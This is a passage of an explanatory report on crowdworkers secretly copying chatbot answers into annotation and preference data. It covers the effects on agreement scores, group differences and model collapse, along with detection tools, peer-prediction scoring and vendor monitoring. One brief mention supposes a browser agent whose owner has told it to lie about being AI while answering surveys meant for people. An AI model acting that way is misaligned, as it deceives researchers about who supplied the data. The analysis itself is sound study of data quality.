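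0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.725

The grader appears to be right 72.5% of the time and is no better than before.

The error also changes which grader looks best. Suppose another grader agrees with people 68% of the time but with the chatbot only 70% of the time. Its measured agreement is 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.686. The developer would choose the first one, even though it is worse at predicting what people think.

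Linguists had this problem long before chatbots. To save time, they often had a program analyse the grammar of each sentence, then had people correct its output and treated the result as a gold standard. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested this practice in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, using two such programs, known as parsers, on 360 sentences. The parsers scored 82.3% and 82.1% against a standard that people had written from scratch. Against a standard made by correcting the first parser's output, the first scored 89.2% and the second 84.9%. When people had corrected the second parser's output instead, the second parser scored higher.

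Both parsers gained from the corrected standards, including the one whose output nobody had seen, because the two made some of the same choices. A grader from one company could likewise gain when annotators copy from another company's chatbot. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against labels from unaided people.

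Berzak and colleagues also assessed the quality of the annotations. A judge who had not worked on the sentence, and did not know where each version came from, compared the versions wherever they differed. Judges preferred the one written from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases, and in 74% to 85% of cases where reviewers had approved a choice that only one parser had made. These reviewers were students with two months' training and further months of practice, so suggested answers can influence trained annotators as well as careless crowdworkers.

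### Agreement rises too

A buyer who worries about quality will usually check whether annotators agree. Suppose two people who both judge for themselves agree 65% of the time, and so do a person and the chatbot. Two people who copy from the chatbot agree 95% of the time, since it occasionally changes its answer. If 30% of annotators copy, both members of a random pair are copying 9% of the time, and average agreement is

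0.91 × 0.65 + 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.677

That increase is too small to attract attention. If 60% copy, both members of a pair copy 36% of the time, and agreement reaches 75.8%. In most projects, a buyer would take this rise as a sign that training or clearer instructions had worked.

Annotators can agree more because they have come to understand the task in the same way. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean rewrote the instructions for one task to define its terms and explain how to handle mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. But alpha can also rise because annotators have started using the same chatbot, and the increase alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

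Copying also distorts a common test of automated graders, which compares how often a grader agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. In the example, both figures were originally 65%. When 30% of annotators copy, the grader agrees with the "human" labels 72.5% of the time and the annotators agree with each other 67.7% of the time, so the grader appears to predict people's judgements better than other people do.

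Nor will a single copier necessarily stand out. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, took groups of human raters, replaced one person at a time with a language model, and measured how much alpha changed. On film ratings the change was small enough for the researchers to call the model statistically indistinguishable from a human rater. On political fact-checking they could not show this. (Failing to show that two things are equivalent doesn't prove that they differ, so the second result is weaker than it sounds.)

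Taking a majority vote doesn't fix mistakes copied from a chatbot, because the annotators who copy them all make the same mistake. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a program's labels made more systematic errors than people who worked alone, whose errors were more random. If three of five annotators copy a wrong answer, it wins the vote, and the two who read the text are outvoted. A vendor that scores annotators by their agreement with the majority would then penalise those two.

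### Differences between groups shrink

Raters with different beliefs judge some responses differently, and copying a chatbot's choices makes these differences look smaller. In the earlier example, 90% of one group of raters and 40% of the other preferred a blunt answer to a gentle one. If 30% of each group instead copied a chatbot that always picks the gentle answer, those shares would fall to 63% and 28%, and the difference between the groups would shrink from 50 percentage points to 35. Detecting a difference 0.7 times as large takes about twice as many raters (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

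The reward model also changes. In the pool with six raters from the first group for every four from the second, the blunt answer's share falls from 70% to 49%, putting the gentle answer slightly ahead.

If some groups copy more than others, copying can also create differences that don't exist. Suppose 60% of each of two groups prefer response A, and the chatbot always picks A. If 10% of the first group copy and 40% of the second, the shares are

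0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64 and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76

A researcher would find a difference of 12 percentage points between two groups with identical tastes. This is a realistic worry because some demographic groups report using chatbots to answer surveys more than others do.

All of this assumes that annotators who copy from a chatbot get the same answer. A chatbot that knows something about its user, or responds to how the user phrases the question, might give different people different answers and preserve part of the difference between groups. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators all saw the same suggestions, so their experiment can't measure how much of the difference would remain.

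### Does machine-made data make models collapse?

A more dramatic fear is that models trained on other models' output will steadily get worse. This fear comes largely from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a paper in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that rare kinds of content disappeared, an effect they called model collapse.

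Suppose 1% of the original sentences contain some unusual construction, and the next model is trained on a sample of 100 sentences. The chance that the sample contains no example is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained without the construction won't produce it, and neither will any later model trained only on that model's output. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain a great many things much rarer than one in a hundred.

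Whether training on machine-made text causes model collapse depends on what else is in the training data. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) notes that Shumailov and colleagues found deterioration both in models trained only on the previous model's text and in models that also saw a small fraction of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested the more realistic case in which machine-made text is added to the original data instead of replacing it, and found that collapse no longer occurred.

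Later work is divided, partly because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, it means that a model's errors grow without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong" collapse, in which as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. A model can stop improving without getting steadily worse, so the two findings are compatible. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) supports this reading, finding that accumulating data prevents collapse but doesn't make successive models better. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for keeping them stable.

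Chatbot use affects preference labels differently from training text. The two responses in a comparison usually come from a model anyway, and the rater adds only the choice between them. A rater who copies a chatbot's choice replaces their own preference with the chatbot's, but doesn't remove rare sentences from the data. The harm is complete in the first round and doesn't require a long chain of models.

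A feedback loop could still form if raters copy from a chatbot trained on earlier copied labels, but the error need not keep growing. Suppose 70% of people prefer the blunt answer, a chatbot trained on their choices always picks it, and 30% of raters copy the chatbot. The blunt answer's share of the labels rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.79, which overstates the majority by nine percentage points. The share stays at 0.79 in later rounds as long as the other 70% of raters keep judging for themselves, because the chatbot already picks the blunt answer every time. If every rater copied, all the labels would favor the blunt answer, and there would be no independent judgments to correct them.

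This is only arithmetic, and there is little experimental evidence on the question. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves the effect of human filtering, as in RLHF, to future work. The research on collapse applies more directly to the example answers that annotators write for a model to imitate, because those are ordinary training text. But developers already have models write most such answers on purpose. A developer who unknowingly buys more model-written answers from annotators pays human rates for text it could have generated itself, and has less control over which model wrote it.

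### When the model is the better labeller

For many labelling tasks, the buyer would lose little if every crowdworker used a good chatbot. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's labels matched those of trained annotators more often than crowdworkers' labels did on several kinds of text, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Models have improved greatly since then.

Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with three doctoral students in political science and 165 crowdworkers on 14 tasks from published studies, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement averaged an alpha of 0.61. Except for the oldest model, which did worse, each model's agreement with the students was between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha was 0.28 and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44. On both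 sets, crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did.

The comparison may favour the models somewhat, because the researchers, who were also the three students, wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the students, so using several models preserves some of the disagreement that copying from a single chatbot would erase. A buyer who does this can still find many of the ambiguous items.

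Chatbot labels can also be so cheap that their quantity makes up for their lower quality. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They trained some on 3,800 crowd labels, which cost $316, and others on 24,774 labels by GPT-5.2, which cost $28. They scored both against the majority judgement of crowdworkers on other comments, a standard that should favour the crowd-trained classifiers. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels still did better for three of the four underlying models. In the best case, their F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the crowd-trained classifiers.

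Even so, GPT-5.2 consistently overestimated hostility in comments about border control, finding it 49 percentage points more often than people did. The classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when they were wrong, so a moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases would miss more of their errors.

If models can do the routine labelling, human effort is better spent on difficult cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) asked experts for help only with those cases. Models used this small amount of input to revise their own labelling instructions, and the revised instructions outperformed ones that experts had written by hand.

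### Why it matters that the buyer knows

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, shows how disclosed AI assistance can improve labels and what would be lost if workers secretly copied a chatbot's answers. Prolific workers and an AI rater, all able to search the web, judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average worker 75.1%. A majority vote among workers was right 80.6% of the time, well below what it would have been if their mistakes had been independent.

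On these figures, a worker who secretly copied the AI's verdicts would have improved the data, but the researchers did better still by combining the AI's verdicts with the workers'. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, accepted its verdict when the runs mostly agreed, and used the workers' majority for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least certain. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. If the workers had copied the AI's verdicts on the 280 sentences, accuracy would have fallen back to 87.7%, and the developer would have paid for human judgement without getting any. Copying from a model does the most damage on cases that are hard for models, and buyers increasingly send people only those cases.

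The effect also depended on what the AI showed workers. When they saw its verdict and reasoning, they did worse than unaided workers on sentences the AI got wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the AI was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong. With this kind of help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Once workers had more practice and could do nearly as well alone, the benefit disappeared, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A rater who pastes a question into a chatbot usually gets both the verdict and the reasoning, the combination that made workers less accurate when the AI was wrong.

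These comparisons don't carry over simply to preferences. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about human preferences. A model could still be better than a single rater at guessing the majority's choice. If 70% of people prefer the blunt answer, a model that always picks it matches the majority every time, while a randomly chosen person does so only 70% of the time. But the model's labels wouldn't show that the other 30% disagree, and the developer could check the model's guess about the majority only by asking people who answered for themselves.

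## Can AI-assisted annotation be detected or prevented?

Buyers can make chatbot use less common, but researchers haven't found a way to stop it, and most detection methods make too many mistakes to be the sole reason for dismissing a rater. In 2023, a ban combined with a technical obstacle cut estimated use on a summarising task from 27.6% to about 16%. Some programs and experienced readers are good at recognising whole articles written by a chatbot, but programs do much worse on short survey answers that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. When raters only click A or B, there is no text to examine, so the most promising test compares raters with one another.

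### Requests and obstacles

On 23 July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues ran an experiment with 720 Prolific workers to test two ways of discouraging chatbot use. One was to ask workers, directly or indirectly, not to use chatbots. Some workers were told only that the researchers expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them. Others were asked to summarise the abstract "in your own words". The rest were told not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and that the researchers would be monitoring them.

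The other way was to make a chatbot harder to use. Within each of these groups, some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, and some worked on a page that blocked copying and pasting. This made nine groups of about 80 people. The researchers' classifier gave these estimates of chatbot use:

| | Ordinary text | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
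| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Ban with a warning | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The ban worked best when combined with an obstacle, and it worked equally well with either one. The groups are small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 35% for the 27.6% estimate, and from 12% to 20% for the 15.8% estimate. Across all nine groups, the ban and both obstacles had detectable effects. The indirect request lowered use by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

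The proportional reduction may be larger than it looks. If 5 percentage points of each estimate were false alarms, real use would have fallen by about half, from 22.6% to 10.8%.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the workers whether they had used AI tools and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Among those who saw ordinary text, the ban cut the share who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of AI use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The ban seems to have reduced admissions more than actual use, so a buyer who relied on workers' answers would have greatly overestimated its effect.

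Obstacles to chatbot use can also hide evidence of it. Workers who admitted using a chatbot finished 21.9% faster than the others, but Veselovsky and colleagues found no significant difference in speed in the groups that faced an obstacle. Blocking pasting also means there is no record of who pasted what.

One drawback of the ban was that workers who read it kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries. The result was similar among summaries that the classifier labelled as human. The researchers suspect that these workers avoided reusing phrases from the abstract. If so, the ban led honest workers to write worse summaries because they feared being suspected of cheating.

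### Obstacles that newer tools get around

Showing the abstract as an image stopped being much of an obstacle within about two months, when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could read images. Other tools let a user send text to a model by selecting it, without copying it. Blocking paste still forces a person to retype the chatbot's answer, which is tedious for a 100-word summary. But it doesn't hinder a rater who only has to click on A or B, or an agent that operates the browser and can type the answer itself.

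Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They used keystrokes, pasting and the answers themselves to estimate chatbot use, which was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that any of them had. This result is encouraging but not conclusive. If 5% of people given that instruction still used a chatbot, a group of 50 would include none of them about 8% of the time.

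On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting instead, and data quality got worse. Keeping workers from using a chatbot doesn't make them care about the task, so someone who would have pasted in a fluent answer may type a few careless words.

No participant seems to have used a browser agent, so the researchers tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity themselves. The agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. A question addressed to AI systems is therefore worth including because it takes little effort to add, although it won't catch an agent whose owner has told it to lie.

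### Programs that look for machine text

Detection programs score each text by how machine-like it is. Researchers often judge these programs by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors on short answers like those annotators often write. They started with three surveys from before 2020, so people had written all the original answers. They then had language models polish those answers, write new ones from the question alone, or complete a whole survey in the style of a particular respondent.

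| Use of AI | AUROC of the best detector |
|---|---|
| Writing the whole answer | 0.81–0.93 |
| Polishing a person's answer | 0.64–0.74 |
| Agent imitating a respondent | 0.55–0.68 |

The ranges cover the different surveys and, for agents, different instructions. They overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the best one varied and a buyer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. On the survey of doctoral students, a detector called RADAR did far worse than chance. When models had written the whole answer, it rated the human answer as more suspicious than the model's about three times out of four.

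A classifier built for one task can do much better. In tests on held-back examples, at least 99% of the summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier flagged were machine-made, and it caught more than 96% of the machine-made ones. But they trained it on hundreds of summaries that people had written of the same abstracts before ChatGPT existed. A new annotation project has no such collection, and a worker can use a different model or ask for a different style.

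Even a good classifier may be more reliable for estimating AI use across a group than for judging one person. Of the summaries from the first Prolific study, this classifier flagged 33.3% and the commercial detector GPTZero flagged 28.5%. But both flagged the same summary only about 24% of the time, and they disagreed on about 14.5% of the summaries. (The paper's appendix appears to have swapped two of the figures, and only this reading fits the totals.) So the two programs disagreed on nearly two in five of the summaries that at least one of them flagged.

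Detection improves somewhat when it considers a respondent's behaviour across a whole set of answers. In Wang and colleagues' mental health survey, agents answered about ten optional questions, while people answered two. Agents' answers also varied less in length, and people more often gave answers of a word or two. The researchers compared each respondent with five known humans on four such signs and used the most suspicious sign as the respondent's score. This raised the average AUROC for detecting agents from 0.61 to 0.75. On one survey, it fell to 0.56 when the agent was told to skip some questions and write less.

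The method also needs several written answers per person. A rater who critiques every comparison would supply plenty, but conscientious people also fill in every box.

### Readers who know the style

Some people are better at detecting AI-written text than most programs. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words, half by journalists and half by AI. Four who seldom used chatbots, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written. They did little better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

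Five people who regularly used chatbots for writing or editing judged whether 300 articles were written by AI, and their majority vote was right about 299 of them. In the hardest test, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1-pro a list of the clues these readers relied on and told it to avoid them.

| Detector | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | AI articles caught in the hardest test |
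|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| The reader who caught the fewest | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Pangram (commercial) | 98.0% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 85.3% | 0.7% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars (open) | 66.7% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

The panel was accurate because its members voted on each article. One member wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles, and another missed every AI-generated article that had been disguised. When a single reviewer checks a contractor's work, there are no other votes to correct that reviewer's mistakes.

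Even the panel's false positive rate of zero is less certain than it looks, because it is based on only 150 human articles. A panel that wrongly flagged 2% of human articles would still make no mistakes on a sample that size about 5% of the time. The researchers also chose four of the five readers because their backgrounds resembled that of a reader who had done very well early on, and all the AI articles came from models that are now old.

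Cost limits the method to spot checks. At $2 per reader, a panel of five costs $10 per text, ten times what the Mechanical Turk workers earned for writing a summary in 2023. A two-sentence critique also gives readers far fewer clues than an article.

### Who gets accused

Suppose a buyer has 1,000 workers, 100 of whom use agents. The buyer applies Wang and colleagues' behavioural test and accepts false alarms for 5% of honest workers. At that setting the test catches 27.7% of agents, so the buyer accuses

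100 × 0.277 ≈ 28 guilty workers and 900 × 0.05 = 45 innocent ones

More than 60% of the flagged workers are innocent, and 72 agent users go undetected. A stricter setting with a 1% false alarm rate flags about 16 agent users and 9 innocent workers. The ratio of correct to false accusations depends heavily on how common agent use is. If only 20 of the 1,000 workers used agents, the stricter setting would flag about 3 of them and 10 innocent workers.

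A crowdworker who is wrongly accused of using AI can lose more than the payment for one task. Xu and Malkin, for example, accepted only people with an approval rate above 98%, so two rejections in 100 tasks would exclude a worker. Many Outlier contributors would lose 70% to 100% of their income if they were dismissed.

People who write in a second language are at particular risk of being wrongly suspected of letting a chatbot do their work. A contractor in Manila might read two responses carefully, choose the better one, draft an explanation in Tagalog and have a chatbot translate it. The English would then be the chatbot's, even though the contractor made the judgement. Grammar checkers create a similar problem because they remove mistakes, which are a sign that a person wrote the text. Russell and colleagues' readers mentioned grammar or punctuation in about a quarter of the explanations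 of their verdicts, because chatbots rarely make mistakes and people often do.

The low error rates come from tests on text by people other than annotators. The human-written articles in Russell and colleagues' test came from outlets such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, where professionals write and proofread everything.

Xu and Malkin point out that researchers can't tell an answer that a chatbot wrote from one that it only tidied up. Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic. A buyer who mainly wants annotators to choose between A and B could avoid some of this problem by letting them use translation and grammar tools for their explanations. The style of an explanation would then no longer count against an annotator, but the buyer would need another way to check the choice.

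### A test for clicks

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check annotators' choices without knowing the correct answers. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how their answers relate to other people's answers to the same questions.

An older method of this kind, for items with two options, takes how often a rater agrees with a peer on the same item and subtracts how often the rater's answer to one item matches the peer's answer to a different item. Without the subtraction, a lazy rater could score well by always giving the most common answer. If only 5% of messages are toxic, someone who always clicks "not toxic" will agree with careful raters about 95% of the time.

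Scoring raters by how often they agree with a peer on the same item, minus how often their answers match on different items, stops lazy raters but not those who copy from a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot chooses A on half the items and B on the other half, and honest raters agree with it, and with each other, on 70% of items. Any two raters' answers to different items match half the time, so two honest raters each score 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A copier paired with an honest rater also scores 0.20. Two copiers always agree, so each scores 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, which is higher than the honest raters' score.

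Zhang and colleagues' solution is for the buyer to put the items to a chatbot too, and to compare only items on which it gave the same answer. Take the items where it says A. Each honest rater chooses A on 70% of them. Two honest raters both choose A on 55% and both choose B on 15%, so they agree on 70%. If their choices had nothing in common beyond the chatbot's answer, they would agree on

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

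or 58%. Their score is 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12.

A copier chooses A on every item in this set and agrees with an honest peer 70% of the time, as an honest rater does. But the copier's answers also match the peer's answers to *different* items from the set 70% of the time, so the copier's score is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. Two copiers compared with each other also score 1 − 1 = 0, and someone who clicks at random scores zero on average.

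The score of 0.12 measures what both raters noticed beyond what the chatbot's answer reveals. Perhaps, on the items where they chose B, they both saw that response A was patronising. A rater who copies the chatbot's answers on a random half of the items scores 0.06 against an honest peer.

The score is reliable only if each person rates many items. With these numbers, and with the score averaged over many comparisons with peers, an honest rater's score would have a standard error of about 0.10 after 20 items, so roughly one honest rater in nine would score below zero by chance. After 180 items, the standard error would be about 0.03, and almost no honest rater would score below zero.

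### How well it works on real data

The method relies on the items being similar in kind, several people judging each one, and the raters being interchangeable. Its most important assumption is that, after accounting for the buyer's chatbot labels, two honest raters still have more in common than two copiers, or a copier and an honest rater.

Zhang and colleagues checked this last assumption with five language models and two real datasets. In one dataset, Mechanical Turk workers had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, Prolific workers had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses, with four judgements on each pair. The assumption generally held when the buyer used the same model as the copiers, but when the buyer used a different model, the copiers' answers often still had much in common with honest people's.

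Real datasets don't show which workers cheated, so the researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4's labels, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the majority answer. On the preference data, the new score ranked an honest worker above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of four other methods. It was also more consistent, reaching at least 77% in nine out of ten trials, while no other method reached more than 45% that often. On labels for hateful comments, it barely improved on the older method, scoring 85% against 84%.

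That is useful for deciding whose work to look at again but isn't enough to dismiss anyone, because some of the original workers scored lower than the average cheat. Those workers may have had harder items, or some may already have been cheating. The preference data came out in 2024, when chatbots were in wide use, but the experiment treats every original label as honest.

### Cheats it misses and people it wrongs

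A rater who uses a different chatbot from the one in the buyer's calculation can escape detection. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several popular models and keeping each rater's lowest score, which helps only if the rater used one of those models.

The method also assumes that people who copy do so regardless of their own opinion. It may miss someone who combines their own judgement with the chatbot's, for example by marking a comment as toxic if either they or the chatbot would label it that way. A stronger version of the guarantee covers such strategies, but only if the buyer's labels account for nearly everything the copiers' answers have in common. Even two separate runs of the same model failed that test. The researchers consider this kind of blending impractical for someone who only wants to save effort.

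Selective copying seems more likely. A rater might judge short answers personally and send only the longest legal memos to a chatbot. If the memos are a tenth of the work, the rater's overall score will hardly change, but the buyer will have lost the human judgements that cost the most to obtain.

An honest rater with unusual taste can also score badly. Suppose someone also chooses A on 70% of the items where the chatbot says A, but often disagrees with the other raters about which ones. If this person and a typical peer both choose A on 45% of these items and both choose B on 5%, they agree on 50%, and the score is 0.50 − 0.58 = −0.08, which is lower than a copier's. A buyer who removed the lowest scorers could therefore remove a minority's views from the data. Comparing raters only within their own group might help, but every item would need several raters from each group, and members of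 a group often disagree too.

Agreement doesn't prove good judgement either. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people at a task, raters could score well by making the same mistakes. For instance, raters who all trust a confident tone would confirm one another's errors, while a rater who copied the right answers would score zero.

Many preference datasets have only one judgement per pair of responses, so the method won't work on them. A buyer would have to pay for at least a second judgement on many of the pairs. The chatbot labels are less of a burden, because in most of the tests, labelling half of the items was enough to beat the older method.

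### What researchers do about it

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to take part. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.)

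Most of the 44 relied on impressions. Twenty-eight mentioned writing that seemed like AI, and the same number mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only five used detection software. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI, which is better evidence than style or speed.

Forty-one of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, and 31 of those had taken precautions. The most common precautions were warnings (21 researchers) and attention checks (19). Ten researchers had disabled copying and pasting. Attention checks are a weak defence because AI agents pass nearly all the standard ones.

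The researchers handled the suspect data in different ways, and some used more than one approach. Twenty-five excluded it, 12 kept it with a label, 11 set it aside for separate analysis, and six kept it with no special treatment. Two published datasets could therefore contain quite different amounts of machine-written text even if the same workers produced them. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they filtered the data and run the analysis both with and without the suspect answers. If the conclusion stays the same, it matters less whether every suspect answer was really machine-written.

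Workers' treatment also depended on which researcher they worked for. Seventeen researchers rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, seven withheld payment and 13 took no action. Taking no action was often reasonable because the evidence was usually subjective.

Researchers disagree on what should count as misuse. Of 120 who gave an opinion, 14 said that crowdworkers should never use language models, while 22 accepted them for editing or correcting grammar. If the instructions don't say what is allowed, a worker's habits that were acceptable on one project could count as cheating on the next.

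### What vendors do about it

Vendors can watch their workers more closely than most researchers can. The former Outlier reviewer "Bob", whose account HuffPost Greece retold, looked for chatbots in random screenshots of contractors' desktops. Screenshots can provide much stronger evidence than writing style, but they wouldn't show a chatbot open on a contractor's phone. "Alice", another worker, said that anyone who knows the usual signs of AI writing can tell the chatbot to avoid them. Russell and colleagues did this in their hardest test, and most of the detection programs failed to detect the text.

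Recording keystrokes would catch some annotators who paste text, and Xu and Malkin recommend it. They told their own participants in the consent form that they would record typing, clicks and mouse movements. The privacy group noyb's complaints about Outlier concern the same kind of monitoring. Closer monitoring may protect honest workers from accusations based on their writing style, but it also intrudes more on all workers.

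An internal document that Cox obtained sets out rules for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. It forbids GPTZero and all other detection software because "They are not reliable." Reviewers look instead for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and the document tells them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation.

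The ban on detection software is defensible for short or polished text, but it leaves the decision to people who may be no more accurate. In Russell and colleagues' test, GPTZero wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human articles, while readers with little experience of chatbot writing wrongly flagged about half. Vendors could measure their reviewers' accuracy by mixing in work known to be human or machine-made, but none seems to have published the results of such a test.

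The document also tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, because people who know the signs can hide them. That is a sensible precaution, but an innocent contractor cannot answer a charge without knowing the evidence. A dismissed contractor showed Cox a letter that cited problems with "authenticity". Such a letter would give someone who had only used a grammar checker little to dispute.

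Mercor's promise to remove anyone it confirms has used AI doesn't explain what counts as confirmation, or whether a contractor can appeal.

Some of the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey would rather reduce the temptation to use AI, with fair pay, interesting tasks and enough time to do them. One prefers a small in-house group whose work gets regular random checks. Alice also complained of starvation wages. The 2023 experiment can't show whether better pay would help, because its researchers offered all nine groups the same rate.

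## Should raters be representative, expert, or agents of the developer?

The right pool of raters depends on the question. Pharmacists can judge whether an answer gives the correct dose of a drug, but their training gives them no special authority to decide what a chatbot should say about abortion. A company that wants answers in its house style needs people who have learned the style guide, whatever their background. Some ratings come from people who have no settled view, and making the pool more representative or more expert will not solve that problem.

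### Three jobs for a rater

Coyne distinguishes these jobs by asking why a developer should accept a rating that it disagrees with. His answers are extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension view, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to decide itself, such as whether a reply is too chatty for the house style. They don't need to be representative. The developer should hire people who reproduce its own choices and test them against its own answers. If two raters disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the style guide has a gap, and the developer can settle the matter.

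A rating can serve as evidence of whether an answer is correct. The correct dose of a drug doesn't depend on what the developer or the public thinks, so the raters should be people who know it, such as pharmacists. Experts disagree often enough that one opinion is rarely sufficient. When they disagree, someone may be wrong or the question may leave out the patient's age or weight, and the developer should find out which.

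Ratings can also be evidence of what people think. Whether it is offensive to repeat a slur from a pop song depends on a community's standards, so the ratings work like a poll. The raters should resemble the community, and if they split 60 to 40, the developer should keep that split as the result.

Under authority, ratings count because of who the raters are. Suppose a user asks whether abortion is wrong, and the developer has to decide whether its chatbot should take a side, describe several views or decline to answer. Reasonable people disagree, and no expert can settle it. Coyne argues that a randomly chosen, representative group could decide such questions as a "mini-legislature". The developer would have to accept the result even if it disliked it. Disagreement is normal in a legislature, so low agreement between raters doesn't indicate poor work. The group needs a fair way to reach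 a decision, and a majority vote is the usual starting point.

Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. A representative group of raters might reasonably decide whether the chatbot answers, but its authority shouldn't extend to deciding who won, because that is a matter of fact.

A single choice between two responses often mixes these roles. If a user asks how to take abortion pills, one response may give the right dose but add a moral lecture, while the other is neutral but gets the dose wrong. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, each with suitable raters and instructions. That costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts in the final score.

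### Agents who look like the public

Instructions often leave it unclear whose standards raters should apply. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor could have judged harm by company policy, by their own conscience or by what most people would think. Coyne suspects that this kind of ambiguity helps explain why raters agree so little.

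He classes InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and favoured prospective raters who agreed with them. Anthropic's 2022 project was closer to evidence, because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. However, the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in a Slack channel.

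A company can legitimately decide how its product should behave, and using raters as an extension of its own judgment has the advantage of keeping responsibility for harmful answers with the company. The problem comes when a developer screens raters for agreement with its staff and then announces that people preferred its model's answers. The public is led to think that other people made the choice, although the company selected them because they shared its preferences. Coyne compares this to money laundering, with responsibility in place of money. OpenAI disclosed in its paper whose preferences it used, but when a company advertises "human feedback" without such details, customers can't tell whose preferences shaped the model.

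### Who gets outvoted, and by whom

A representative pool can outvote the people with most at stake. Suppose a joke mocks a group that makes up 5% of the population. If 80% of that group and 30% of everyone else find the joke harmful, the share in a perfectly representative pool is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.325

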